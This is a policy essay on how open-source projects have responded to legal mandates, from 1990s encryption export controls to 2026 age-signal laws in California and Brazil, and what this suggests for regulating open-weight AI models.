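# How open-source communities respond to legal mandates, and what this predicts for open-weight AI models

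## Who a law can reach in an open-source project

Open-source software has source code, the text that programmers write, that anyone may read, copy, change and pass on. Volunteers produce much of it, often across many countries and with no company behind them. Since the 1990s, governments have made laws that apply to this work, including controls on exporting encryption, requirements to establish users' ages and rules on what online services may carry. Some projects obeyed. Others moved the affected work abroad, did the minimum the wording required, refused, split into rival versions, shut out the country concerned or lobbied for an exemption.

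Open-weight AI models now raise the same problem. Anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Lawmakers are considering safety duties for the people who release, host and modify these models. A common objection is that nobody could enforce such duties, because the files are already everywhere and the people who alter them are hard to find. How far that objection holds depends on whom the law addresses. A court can fine an identifiable person or organisation that has money, but that person or organisation may have no control over the software.

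### From contributor to user

The program systemd starts a Linux computer and supervises whatever runs on it. Most people get Linux as a distribution, an operating system assembled from many open-source projects. Most major distributions were using systemd by default when the non-profit Software in the Public Interest (SPI) took on the project in *Resolution 2018-09-02.jrk.1* (2018).

Anyone can propose a change to systemd, under a username if they prefer. About 2,790 people have code in the program, according to *systemd*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects. Each is subject to some country's laws, but few have any say over what the project releases.

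That power belongs to the maintainers, who decide what enters the official version. systemd's *Governance*, the project's short rulebook, names six of them. Any nontrivial change needs approval from a maintainer other than its author. If a disagreement persists, the maintainer of that part of the program settles it. If that part has no maintainer, the project leader, Lennart Poettering, decides. Linuxiac's *Systemd Creator Lennart Poettering Joins New Linux Integrity Startup* identifies his employer as Amutable, a new company in Berlin, so a German authority that wanted systemd changed would know whom to contact.

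The people who write a project's code often don't hold its money, because receiving donations and signing contracts usually takes a legal entity, which many volunteer projects are not. Some set up a foundation, a non-profit devoted to one project or a family of them. Others rely on a fiscal sponsor, an existing non-profit that holds funds and property for them. One such sponsor is Software in the Public Interest (SPI), a corporation with its legal seat in New York. SPI says that it does not own, govern or control its projects, and that most of them are unincorporated associations of individuals. Under the framework in SPI's *Resolution 2004-08-10.iwj.1* (2004), the people in each project continue to make its technical and political decisions. An American court could therefore freeze the donations that SPI holds for a project, but SPI has no power to order a change to the code. The project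 could also leave SPI and ask it to transfer what remains to another American charity.

A distribution such as Debian, one of the oldest, takes systemd from its developers ("upstream"), adapts it and passes it on to users ("downstream"). Debian's developers control only their own version, but that is the one Debian's users get. Debian's legal identity is less clear. Under the constitution that Debian (2022) ratified, the project is an association of individuals who act on their own behalf, and nobody is obliged to do any work for it. Outside bodies hold its property in trust, and Debian lists SPI in the United States and Debian France among them. Kern (2025) wrote on a Debian mailing list that these bodies exist only where the project needed a legal entity for something. A law can reach a commercial distribution such as Red Hat's much more easily, because one company employs the developers,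 takes the money and decides what ships.

*Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive* (Thomsen, 2001), a memorandum by Debian's lawyer, gives the project's account of how a new package reaches users. A developer uploads it to a master server, administrators add it to the archive, and mirrors copy it. Mirrors are servers that other organisations run so that users can download from somewhere nearby. Debian has hundreds of them worldwide, all with the same content. The blog post *Debian Mirrors Hierarchy* (2024) traced the master server to Brown University in the United States. A university has a name, a budget and a legal seat, and it can switch off a server, but it does not decide what Debian contains.

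The user at the end of the line needs no account and can alter the copy on their own machine however they like.

### What the licence permits

None of these people needs permission from the others, because the licence has already given it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets out the usual standard for such licences in ten conditions. A licence must allow anyone to sell the software or give it away as part of a larger collection, and to modify it and distribute the result under the same terms. The program must come with its source code. So if systemd's six maintainers added something to satisfy a law, any competent programmer could remove it and publish the result as a separately maintained version, called a fork. A fork takes little work to make, but it changes very little unless others rely on it, and persuading a distribution to do so is hard.

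The fifth condition bars discrimination against persons or groups. The official reason is the practical one that the widest range of people should be able to contribute, so no licence may lock anyone out. Perens, who led Debian when it adopted the guidelines from which the definition derives, had in mind a licence from the University of California, Berkeley, that barred the South African police from using an electronic design program (*The Open Source Definition*, 1999). Perens thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but the clause remained after apartheid ended because every derived version had to carry it.

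A project might try to escape a law by forbidding use of its software where that law applies, but a licence containing such a ban is not open source by the accepted definition. The Open Source Initiative allows a licence to include a warning that users must obey export laws, but not the restriction itself. The law applies whether or not the licence includes the restriction. As Perens points out, a licence has no force apart from civil and criminal law, so a copyright holder's permission to copy a program is no defence for someone whom a statute forbids to export it.

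### The same path for an open-weight model

Training a model near the frontier takes more money than volunteers have, so the original developer is normally a company or a well-funded institute with a public name and address. It has complete control of the model until release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that after release the original developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and cannot take the release back. If it publishes a corrected version, only those who choose to install it benefit.

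Next are fine-tuners, who train an existing model further to change how it behaves, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Other people compress models to run on cheaper hardware, or publish adapters, small files that modify a model when a user loads the two together. A model made from another is called a derivative. Its maker, who may be a company or just a username, has full control over it but none over the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of download records from the model hub Hugging Face, found a growing layer of these intermediaries between developers and users. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from users with no listed affiliation accounted for about a third of downloads.

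A stranger's change to systemd reaches most users only if a maintainer accepts it, whereas a stranger can release a derivative of an open-weight model without anyone's acceptance. Tse and colleagues stress that one capable team can therefore strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users need no skill to run.

People who use an open-weight model need somewhere to download it. A model hub is a site that stores and distributes model files uploaded by others. Hugging Face, the main one, has more than two million models. A hub is a company with money and a legal seat. It does not write the models, but it can remove a file or restrict who downloads it, so *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) treats hubs as a possible access point for regulators. Its case studies cover Hugging Face, the code-hosting site GitHub and Civitai, another model hub.

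Instead of downloading a model, many users send requests to a company, often called an inference provider or deployer, that runs it on its own servers. This company can log requests, filter answers and cut off customers, so it has much of the control that the original developer gave up. Users who run models on their own computers escape that oversight. They still tend to depend on Hugging Face to find models and on common software to convert and load them, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the local-inference program llama.cpp.

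One organisation can fill several of these roles, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes of the industry in general. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that no single body controls the entire chain, so a law that puts the whole burden on one party makes it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. This is a good argument about fairness but a weaker one about enforcement, because a duty on the hub alone could still change which models are easy to find.

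### The parts of a mandate

A legal mandate has an addressee (the person or body that must comply), a required act, a penalty for not doing it, and a means of enforcement. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, has all four. Most of the difficulty in applying it to open source is in deciding who the addressee is.

The Act applies mainly to manufacturers. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, summarises the European Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026 on who counts as one. Under the guidance, someone who charges for open-source software is its manufacturer. Responsibility falls on those who publish the software and control its releases, not on people who only contribute code. If an individual sells one version and gives another away, the Act does not cover the free version. A company that does the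 same has the duties of an "open-source software steward" for the free version. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* notes that only a legal person can be a steward. A person who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified product.

Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities since 11 September 2026. Stewards have fewer duties, which OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security, lists as keeping a security strategy, reporting vulnerabilities and cooperating with regulators. Manufacturers face administrative fines and stewards do not, according to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*. National market-surveillance authorities enforce these rules. Other laws rely on prosecutors, private lawsuits, or orders to a chokepoint, an intermediary such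 as a host or payment processor that many people depend on and that a state can readily compel.

Volunteers who give systemd away as individuals are outside the Act. It is arguable whether SPI is a steward, because a steward must ensure the viability of the software it supports and SPI disclaims control over its projects. A company that sells a device containing systemd is clearly a manufacturer and must exercise due diligence over the components it builds in. The duty therefore falls on the party with money and a legal seat, which has a reason to press the maintainers for changes but cannot force them to make any. Laws written with ordinary companies in mind can fit open-source projects even less well. California's age-signal law, for example, places its duty on operating-system providers, a term that describes Apple better than Debian.

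### Weighing the options

A simple comparison helps in thinking about what a project will do. Let C be the cost of complying, L the cost of leaving the country and X the cost of excluding its users. Carrying on regardless has a cost too, the expected penalty, which is the chance of enforcement p multiplied by the size of the penalty F. The project then picks the smallest of

C, p × F, L and X.

Suppose, with invented figures, that complying would take $20,000 worth of work and the fine is $500,000. If the chance of enforcement is 1 in 100, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the project ignores the law. At 1 in 10, the expected penalty is $50,000 and the project complies, unless leaving or exclusion is cheaper. If blocking downloads from the country costs only $2,000, the project blocks them in both cases. The chance of enforcement depends heavily on whom the law addresses. It is much higher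 for a hub with offices than for a fine-tuner known only by a username, even if the duty and the fine are identical.

Real projects reason somewhat like this. In 2001 Debian asked its lawyer, Thomsen, what it would take to keep encryption software on its main American server. Debian developer Sam Hartman wrote that the project wanted to send the government as few notifications as possible, because they made work for both sides. Thomsen replied that one notification would cover the existing archive, with another for each new program that used encryption, so C was small. Thomsen also suggested that Debian consider blocking downloads from countries under American embargo, together with a licence term or a warning screen. X was larger here than it looked, because the licence term would have conflicted with the rule against discrimination, and a block on Debian's own server would not have affected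 copies on mirrors that other people ran.

Yet Hartman's statement of the project's aims is more cautious than the formula, which trades liability against value. Debian wanted to minimise everyone's liability first, and to maximise the value of its work only within that limit. This makes sense for volunteers, because a fine that a large company could treat as an expense might ruin an individual, who will reasonably fear it even when p is tiny. The person who decides is also not always the one who pays. SPI does not normally indemnify the members of its projects, and it acknowledges that an unforeseen court judgment over one project could reduce the funds available to others.

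The formula's largest omissions are conviction and reputation. Some developers will refuse a requirement that is easy to meet because they think it wrong, or drop the task, as Debian's constitution allows its developers to do. Others will comply with a law that nobody enforces because they think it right or because breaking it would embarrass their employer. A maintainer may lose contributors by complying, and a company may lose customers by refusing. One could add these losses to C or F only by guessing their size, and anyone who guesses after the event can make the formula fit whatever the project did. The comparison is therefore an aid to thought, most useful where money, time and legal risk dominate the choice. They may not dominate for Debian, whose free-software guidelines are a founding document that can be replaced only by a three-to-one majority of the developers who vote.

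## Moving the work abroad to escape encryption export controls

In October 1996 Oskar Pearson asked on the Linux kernel mailing list how developers would handle American limits on exporting encryption. He wanted to know whether someone would maintain the kernel, the core of the operating system, outside the United States, or whether the encryption code would circulate separately as patches that users added themselves. Johnson (1996) replied within a week and pointed to a project that seemed to have found a solution in Canada.

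Maintaining the whole kernel abroad would have been relocation (also called jurisdiction shopping), which means moving development, hosting or the legal seat to a country whose law permits the activity. Circulating foreign-made patches would have been partition, in which a project splits off only the legally restricted part and makes or hosts it elsewhere. Partition lets most developers stay where they are, but somebody has to keep the two parts compatible and users have to fetch both.

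### What the American rules covered

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department controlled its export like that of guns and tanks. These controls covered encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both military and non-military uses.

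Key length matters because an attacker without the key can try every possible one. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. After a technical review, the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, and later with 56-bit keys. Americans could buy 128-bit versions of the same products. *RSA Down Under* (McLellan, 1999), a mailing-list post by a consultant to the parent company of the security company RSA, reports that in January 1999 RSA was about to offer $10,000 to anyone who could break a 56-bit message in less than a day.

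The concessions on key length did nothing for open-source developers. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explains that they applied only to compiled programs, because anyone who has the source code can lengthen the key. Most open-source software was exempt from the export rules because it was publicly available, so developers could post it on an American website. The exemption expressly excluded encryption, and posting encryption code online counted as exporting it because people abroad could download it. Hecker concluded that in practice there was no legal way to send encryption source code out of the United States electronically, except to Canada. Two lower courts had ruled for the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that code was protected speech, but the government kept applying the rules to everyone else.

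The controls also covered programs that contained no encryption but had hooks, which are connection points built for it. Apache, the web-server project, derived its code from a server written at NCSA, an American research centre. The NCSA server had hooks for publicly available encryption libraries. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, required NCSA to warn Apache that redistributing the old code was illegal. Apache deleted its copies of the NCSA server and every version of its own before 0.6.5.

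Moving a server abroad would not have been enough to escape the export controls. They also applied to foreign products containing American code, so a program written mostly in Sweden could need American permission if it included an American library. The controls restricted technical help that Americans gave to foreign encryption projects, too. But printed books were exempt, because the American constitution gives them special protection.

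### Working from Canada

The project Johnson had noticed was OpenBSD, a free operating system focused on security. It was already based in Canada, with its code repository in Calgary, so the burden of leaving the United States (L in the earlier comparison) was close to zero. The project stated on its website that anyone could legally export encryption from Canada, and it told people outside the two countries not to download the encryption files from an American server, although the files were identical.

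Some people believed that American encryption could be exported through Canada, because Americans could send it there without a licence and Canadians could then send it on. Mynhier (1996), on a mailing list of the related NetBSD project, asked whether OpenBSD could lawfully re-export its encryption if it had originally come from the United States. Bates explains in *Cryptography Export Controls*, a later account of the rules, that Canadian law required a permit to export goods of American origin. Bertrand (1999) gave the accepted answer on another NetBSD list, that the restriction did not apply to OpenBSD's encryption because none of it had been created in the United States.

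Canada's general controls on encryption exports resembled the American ones. Spencer, correcting a claim on the Linux kernel list that Canada had no such rules, wrote that the difference was a blanket exemption for "public domain" software. The term here also covers copyrighted programs that anyone may pass on. The same exemption appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 33 countries, including the United States, on exports of arms and dual-use goods, but each member decides how to apply it. OpenBSD was therefore relying on Canada's lenient reading of a shared policy, and Canada could change that reading. After the Canadian government invited comments on its encryption policy in February 1998, a message titled *OpenBSD possibly affected by Canadian Export Laws* (1998) soon circulated.

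OpenBSD needed to keep American work out of its encryption. OpenBSD's *Cryptography* lists components from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Greece, Norway and Sweden. The developers compiled releases in Canada, Sweden and Germany, and used a Swedish version of Kerberos, their login system. They wrote their own driver for an encryption chip from the company Hifn instead of using an existing American one, though they also thought theirs fitted the system better. The page ends with an appeal for non-American cryptographers.

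The most successful product of this arrangement was OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to distant computers over an encrypted connection. Most of its developers lived outside the United States. The exception was Niels Provos, a German studying in Michigan. Linux Today's *How SSH was freed* reports that he crossed the border to Windsor, Ontario, and sent his code to Calgary from a local computer lab. According to the OpenSSH project history, the developers started from an older free version of SSH on 26 September 1999 and released their own on 1 December. Five years after the project began, the team reported that OpenSSH ran on devices ranging from mobile phones to Cray supercomputers.

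FreeS/WAN, which encrypted network traffic for Linux, did most of its development in Canada too and went further in excluding Americans. According to its *Cryptography Export Restrictions*, the project accepted no code from any American citizen or resident, "not even small bug fixes". It feared that a single American contribution would raise the question of whether American law applied to the whole program, and might put the contributor at legal risk. Americans could still report bugs and join discussions on the public mailing list, because the project regarded these public messages as constitutionally protected speech. The project advised them against private correspondence, which the government might treat as technical assistance. When the United States relaxed its rules in January 2000, FreeS/WAN kept the ban because it thought several points were still unclear.

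FreeS/WAN split the work on Linux. The kernel's developers carried on as before while a foreign team wrote the encryption, which was legal abroad, and users got it only if they or their distribution added it. Many distributions had a reason not to. Red Hat, a leading commercial distribution, did not include FreeS/WAN, and MacCana (2002) told an Australian Linux users' list that this was because Red Hat was an American company. A reply pointed out that the law was no longer a serious obstacle by then, so either Red Hat was being cautious or the old division of labour had continued after the reason for it was gone.

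### Debian, PGP and Netscape

Debian split its archive by location. The main archive stayed in the United States, while packages such as ssh and the email-encryption program PGP went on a server called non-US, which was abroad, as were all its mirrors. Debian's *What about the US export regulation limitations?* explains that users who wanted these packages had to add the server's address to a configuration file. Debian's authorship rules were looser than OpenBSD's, at least by the end. In 2002 Hartman wrote that he and other American maintainers maintained programs of American origin in non-US, and that nobody had objected when he raised the legal issues more than a year earlier.

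Debian kept its separate non-US archive for years after the export controls were relaxed in 2000. In 2001 it asked Thomsen about moving encryption into the main archive, but it did not release a version without non-US until June 2005. According to Debian Wiki's *The non-US archive*, 29 packages were still there that May, and only five of them could not move to the main archive. Workarounds like this can remain after the law is relaxed because volunteers have to find time to remove them.

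PGP's supporters used the exemption for books. In June 1997, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc. published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Activists bought a set and took it to Norway, where they scanned the pages and used character-recognition software to turn the images back into code. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* quotes one of the activists, Schumacher, as saying that neither the company nor PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, had any part in this. But the company did point out in its own notice that a printed book of encryption code was not subject to the export rules.

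The scanning was slow because one misread character can stop a program from working. Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, put the number of volunteer proofreaders at about 80. According to the project's own account, which Financial Cryptography (2008) reproduces, more than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, or roughly ten minutes a page. Dividing the work among a motivated international group kept each person's share small, and it gave Europeans full-strength PGP whose source code had left the United States legally.

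Netscape could not avoid the rules so easily, because it was a large American company with a famous product. In January 1998 it announced that it would publish the source code of its Communicator suite, which included its web browser, by 31 March. The open-source version was called Mozilla. In *Freeing the Source*, an account from inside the project, Hamerly, Paquin and Walton (1999) recall that the government insisted on removing all encryption and every hook that called it. One team's only job was to keep in constant contact with the NSA and manage compliance. Glave (1998), in *Aussies Out to Give Mozilla Crypto Punch*, attributed the removal instead to Netscape's licence for RSA's encryption methods. Both explanations could be true, but the licence would not explain why Netscape had to remove the hooks.

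McLellan wrote that an overseas team led by the Australians Eric Young and Tim Hudson put the encryption back "overnight". The word may be loose, since McLellan was a friendly witness writing nine months later, when RSA had hired both men. But McLellan also dates the finished browser, Cryptozilla, to before an Australian official attacked its makers in June 1998, so the work took less than three months.

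The team made the repair quickly partly because it could build on three years of earlier work outside American control. Young and Hudson had published SSLeay, a free library for encrypting web connections, in 1995. Glave reported on 30 March, the day before Netscape's release, that they had formed a ten-member Mozilla Crypto Group. Another member, Farrell McKay, had written Fortify, a patch that restored the export version of Netscape's browser to full 128-bit strength. A team that had to write the library from scratch would have needed far longer.

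Cryptozilla did not solve Netscape's problem, because the company could not adopt foreign encryption and then export the result. The official project had to wait for the law to change. Mozilla was still developing its open-source security code in 2000. After the rules changed, Mozilla's *Sun-Netscape Alliance To Contribute Source Code for Security Libraries* announced a contribution of the necessary libraries. A determined user could therefore have an open-source browser with strong encryption within weeks or months of the release, but the official version took about two years longer.

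### Counting the products made abroad

Opponents of the controls argued that the rules only sent business overseas. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to measure the foreign supply. The researchers, from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, started from an earlier database, posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. They identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in a December 1997 count. Britain, Germany and Canada produced the most.

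The survey involved organizations with a stake in its result. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of it, and Network Associates sold encryption. The total is also a poor measure of the products' strength, since the researchers could confirm keys longer than 56 bits in only 167 of them. They concentrated on finding new products and updated only some of the old entries, so a few of the 805 may have been defunct. Still, the total would have to be about ten times too high before it supported the claim that foreigners depended on American encryption.

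Showing that the controls caused the growth is harder. The web was expanding quickly, and foreign programmers would have written encryption software anyway. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that their data would need economic analysis to explain the increase. Their best evidence of cause is the example of one German company, Brokat, which they took from a report by a US government advisory committee. Brokat offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet-banking software.

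In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise when governments were considering mandatory backdoors, which would let the authorities read encrypted data. They collected about 600 entries from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores, GitHub and general searches. They ended with 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. About a third of those 546 were open source.

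This total was also a minimum, and the researchers said they could easily have found dozens more. The two teams searched differently and very few products appear in both lists, so the drop from 805 foreign products to 546 should not be read as a decline. The later team assigned each product to a country from its company's headquarters, a contact address or sometimes the registration of its web domain, which is a weak guide to where an international group of volunteers works. They found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, but they relied on marketing material and did not test the software.

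Schneier and colleagues concluded that a national backdoor law would fail because criminals could easily switch to foreign products. Their survey supports the claim that alternatives exist, but it doesn't show whether people would use them, and they note that the most widely used products were American. A law can determine what most people have on their computers even when hundreds of alternatives are available. Schneier and colleagues expected this and considered it an argument against backdoors, because the people left with weakened products would mostly be innocent.

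### What the workarounds cost

Developers had to do some work twice for purely legal reasons. The clearest example is the Australian subsidiary that RSA set up with Young and Hudson to sell strong encryption worldwide. The Commerce Department told the *Wall Street Journal* that no American technology or personnel could be used to make the product. By McLellan's account, the two men spent months proving this to American examiners. Young rewrote from scratch every part of SSLeay whose foreign origin he could not document. RSA's engineers had to compare his version of the RC4 cipher with the American original to show that it was independent. Volunteers seldom had the resources for that kind of proof, which may be why OpenBSD and FreeS/WAN preferred simple rules about who could contribute.

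Those rules kept a large share of the world's cryptographers from contributing. When Young and Hudson joined RSA, other developers formed OpenSSL to continue their free library, and McLellan noted that American law forbade Americans to take part. Nobody can count the patches Americans would otherwise have written, but the loss was probably serious for small projects in a specialised field, even though OpenSSH shows that a good team could manage without American contributors.

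Ordinary users abroad who downloaded the standard export browser got weak encryption unless they knew about Fortify or a foreign alternative. Weak encryption also spread into software that had no legal need for it. The Mozilla Crypto Group planned to support old keys of 56 bits or less alongside full-strength ones, because its browser had to connect to sites that used them. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets. It also suggested that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose products. The export rules failed to keep strong encryption from people who wanted it, but for several years they kept it out of the default product for many people who did not think about encryption.

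### Why relocation worked, and when it would not

The American rules restricted exporting strong encryption, but not using or importing it. A project in Canada could therefore supply everyone, including Americans, as long as none of its code was exported from the United States. OpenSSH also had to deal with RSA's American patent, which restricted use inside the United States even though the program was written in Calgary. As Linux Today reported, Americans had to wait for the patent to expire in September 2000, while the rest of the world could ignore it. Moving a project abroad likewise does not avoid a law that applies wherever the user is, unless the project gives up those users or nobody enforces the law against foreigners.

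Moving the work abroad also required people and code already outside the reach of US law. Young and Hudson could repair Mozilla quickly because they were Australians with an Australian library. An American company that rented an office in Sydney would still have had American staff and code. Moving the servers would have achieved little if all the competent cryptographers had been American citizens.

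Relocation worked only while the host country allowed it, and that permission was less secure than it looks in retrospect. In June 1998 Robbie Costmeyer, the Australian defence official in charge of export controls, publicly suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under a law on weapons of mass destruction. The ordinary export controls did not apply to them because those covered encryption on disks but not downloads. The communications minister took the other side and described the country's policy as an opportunity for local companies. Commercial interest probably protected relocated projects as much as principle did. An Irish official credited lenient export rules with attracting more than 400 foreign companies. FreeS/WAN reduced its dependence on Canada's goodwill by asking supporters to keep public copies in their own countries, if their laws allowed it.

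Two later cases in the survey by Schneier and colleagues fit this pattern. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, but at least three forks continued, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. The survey does not attribute the shutdown to any law, so the case shows only that widely copied code can survive after its original developers abandon it. France was also not a safe location for a fork, since the survey says its government seemed very interested in requiring backdoors. The German government had publicly rejected them.

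Silent Circle, a company that sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in the same year. Schneier and colleagues cite the move as an example of how easily a small company can change countries. A new headquarters would not have satisfied the export rules of the 1990s, which depended on who wrote the code and where it came from. The move mainly changed which government could most easily order the company to alter its product. Any employees, servers or customers it kept in the United States would have remained subject to American law.

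## Complying at the lowest cost with age-signal laws

Moving abroad does little to help a project avoid age-signal laws, because they apply where the user is. Many projects therefore considered minimal compliance, which means doing the least that a law's wording requires, whether or not that serves the law's purpose. This minimum depended on the wording, which differed between California's and Brazil's laws.

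### What California's law requires

California's governor approved AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, on 13 October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is meant to let app developers learn roughly how old their users are without each developer having to collect identity documents.

California Legislature's *AB-1043 Age verification signals* (2025) puts the main duty on the "operating system provider", defined as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a computer, phone or other general-purpose device. As enacted, the Act had no exception for volunteers or free software. *California's Digital Age Assurance Act and Linux distributions*, an article from the news site LWN, pointed out that Debian and Fedora seemed to have the same duties as Apple and Microsoft. The word "develops" may also cover individual contributors. Wombatech's *Current Status*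 (2026), a copy of a tracker that opponents of the law maintain, argues that every contributor to the distribution NixOS could count as a provider. An attorney general would be unlikely to sue thousands of volunteers, but a project without an owner had to guess which members a lawsuit might name.

When someone sets up an account, the operating system must require the account holder, who is an adult or the child's parent, to enter the age or birth date of the device's user. The system then places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. It must send the bracket through an API (a standard way for one program to get data from another) to any app developer who requests it, and may send no more information than the law requires. Developers must request the bracket when a user downloads and launches their app. Once they receive it, the law treats them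 as knowing the user's age range, even if they ignore it. For devices set up before 2027, operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to enter the user's age.

Nobody has to check the birth date a parent enters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, concedes that asking for a birth date "provides no real verification". The Act relies on parents to answer honestly, and its main effect is on app developers, who can no longer claim not to know that a user is a child. The operating system doesn't have to block anything either. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025), the final amendments removed the bill's provisions on parental controls.

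Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each intentional one, and a court can also order the provider to comply. A provider that makes a good-faith effort is not liable for an erroneous signal, such as one caused by a parent lying about a child's age. On its face, this defence doesn't protect a provider that never built an age prompt. The legislature has since passed AB 1856, which exempts open-source operating systems, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Exempt from California’s Age Verification Law* (2026). But in the spring of 2026, projects had to plan for the Act without that exemption.

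### What Brazil requires beyond a declaration

Brazil's Law 15.211, often called the ECA Digital, came into force on 17 March 2026 (Data Privacy Brasil, *Análise dos atos normativos de implementação do ECA Digital*, 2026). It covers digital products that target children or that children are likely to use, wherever the supplier is. Article 12 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025) requires operating systems and app stores to establish users' ages by means that are proportionate, auditable and technically secure. They must also let parents supervise what children use, and offer apps an age signal through an API. A child's downloads need a parent's consent, and silence doesn't count as consent.

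The law's explicit ban on self-declared ages is in Article 9, which covers pornography and other material prohibited for minors. Suppliers of this material must verify age every time someone opens it. Article 12 uses a looser term, *aferir*, roughly "to assess". *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026) defines age assessment broadly enough to include estimating or inferring an age as well as verifying it. The decree defines self-declaration as information that the user provides without further evidence. It therefore isn't clear that an operating system must inspect identity documents, but a typed birth date without further evidence would be hard to describe as auditable.

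Brazilian commentary also suggests that self-declared age is not enough. Data Privacy Brasil's *Descomplicando o ECA Digital* (2026) starts from the view that ticking a box or entering a birth date does not satisfy the law's duties. The government's *FAQ ECA Digital*, on gov.br, says self-declaration is no longer a valid method, though its example is a site with prohibited content. So an operating system provider can comply in California by asking for the user's age, but in Brazil it probably also needs some reason to believe the answer.

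Brazil has not settled how strictly it will apply this to volunteers. The data-protection agency, ANPD, enforces the law, and its *Orientações Preliminares sobre Mecanismos Confiáveis de Aferição de Idade* (2026) is only provisional guidance. ANPD consulted on further guidance about the law's key concepts until 15 June, according to Trench Rossi's *Public Consultation (Tomada de Subsídios) by ANPD* (2026). Article 39 scales some duties to a supplier's size and influence over content, but Article 12 is not among them. In *Nota pública sobre o impacto do ECA Digital em sistemas operacionais*, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) asks ANPD to adjust Article 12 for free and open systems and to distinguish them more clearly from proprietary ones.

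The fines are also poorly suited to volunteers. A company can be fined up to 10% of its group's revenue in Brazil, and a supplier without revenue can be fined between 10 and 1,000 reais per registered user, up to 50 million reais per violation. Many distributions register no users, so on a literal reading their fine would be zero. But Brazilian courts can suspend or ban a service and order internet providers to block it, which works even if the supplier has no money and no office in Brazil.

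### Building the minimum

To comply with the California law, a distribution needed a place to store the user's age, a question to collect it, and an interface through which apps could request the user's age bracket. Different people worked on each part.

systemd got the storage. On 5 March 2026 a contributor, Dylan Taylor, proposed adding an optional birthDate field to its user records, which already had room for names and email addresses. Controlplane Labs' *An Optional Field* reports that the proposal cited the California and Brazilian laws and a similar Colorado bill, SB26-051. Luca Boccassi, a maintainer who works for Microsoft, merged it on 18 March. When someone proposed removing it the next day, the project's leader, Lennart Poettering, closed the request within seven minutes, arguing that the field was optional and "enforces zero policy". One critic later published a fork without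 it, Liberated systemd.

The field holds a full birth date because a year alone could make a 17-year-old look like an adult. As sk explains in *Systemd Merges Age Verification*, only an administrator can set or change it, and systemd never checks it against any record. The field could therefore serve the Act's purpose in a household where a parent administers the computer, but a teenager who installs Linux themselves can enter any date or none.

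When the field appeared in version 261, its official explanation was no longer the one Taylor had given. The release notes, which Dubbs reproduces in *systemd-261.1*, do not mention age laws. They describe the field as closing a gap with LDAP and other systems that organisations use to manage accounts. This use is plausible, since schools may already keep pupils' birth dates in such systems.

Storing a birth date is not enough to comply with AB 1043. systemd doesn't require anyone to enter one, and any application can read the exact date, whereas the Act allows a provider to send only the minimum information. David Edmundson, of the KDE desktop project, opened a separate proposal to address the second problem through xdg-desktop-portal, a component that passes requests between apps and the desktop. An app would submit age thresholds and receive an age range instead of the birth date. The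 proposal was still open in March 2026.

Rainbolt (2026) proposed an earlier, simpler design in *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API*, a discussion on developers' mailing lists. It had three commands. Two would set a user's age or birth date, and the third would return the user's age bracket as a number from 1 to 4. Each distribution could decide how to store the data. Rainbolt saw little need for detailed controls over which apps could request the bracket, because users who cared about privacy could lie. Foré (2026), the founder of elementary OS, replied in the same discussion that the interface should use the word "declaration" instead of "verification".

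Another participant, Aigars Mahinovs, suggested that Debian might comply just by offering an optional package that a concerned parent could install. This would have taken the least work, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires an answer during account setup.

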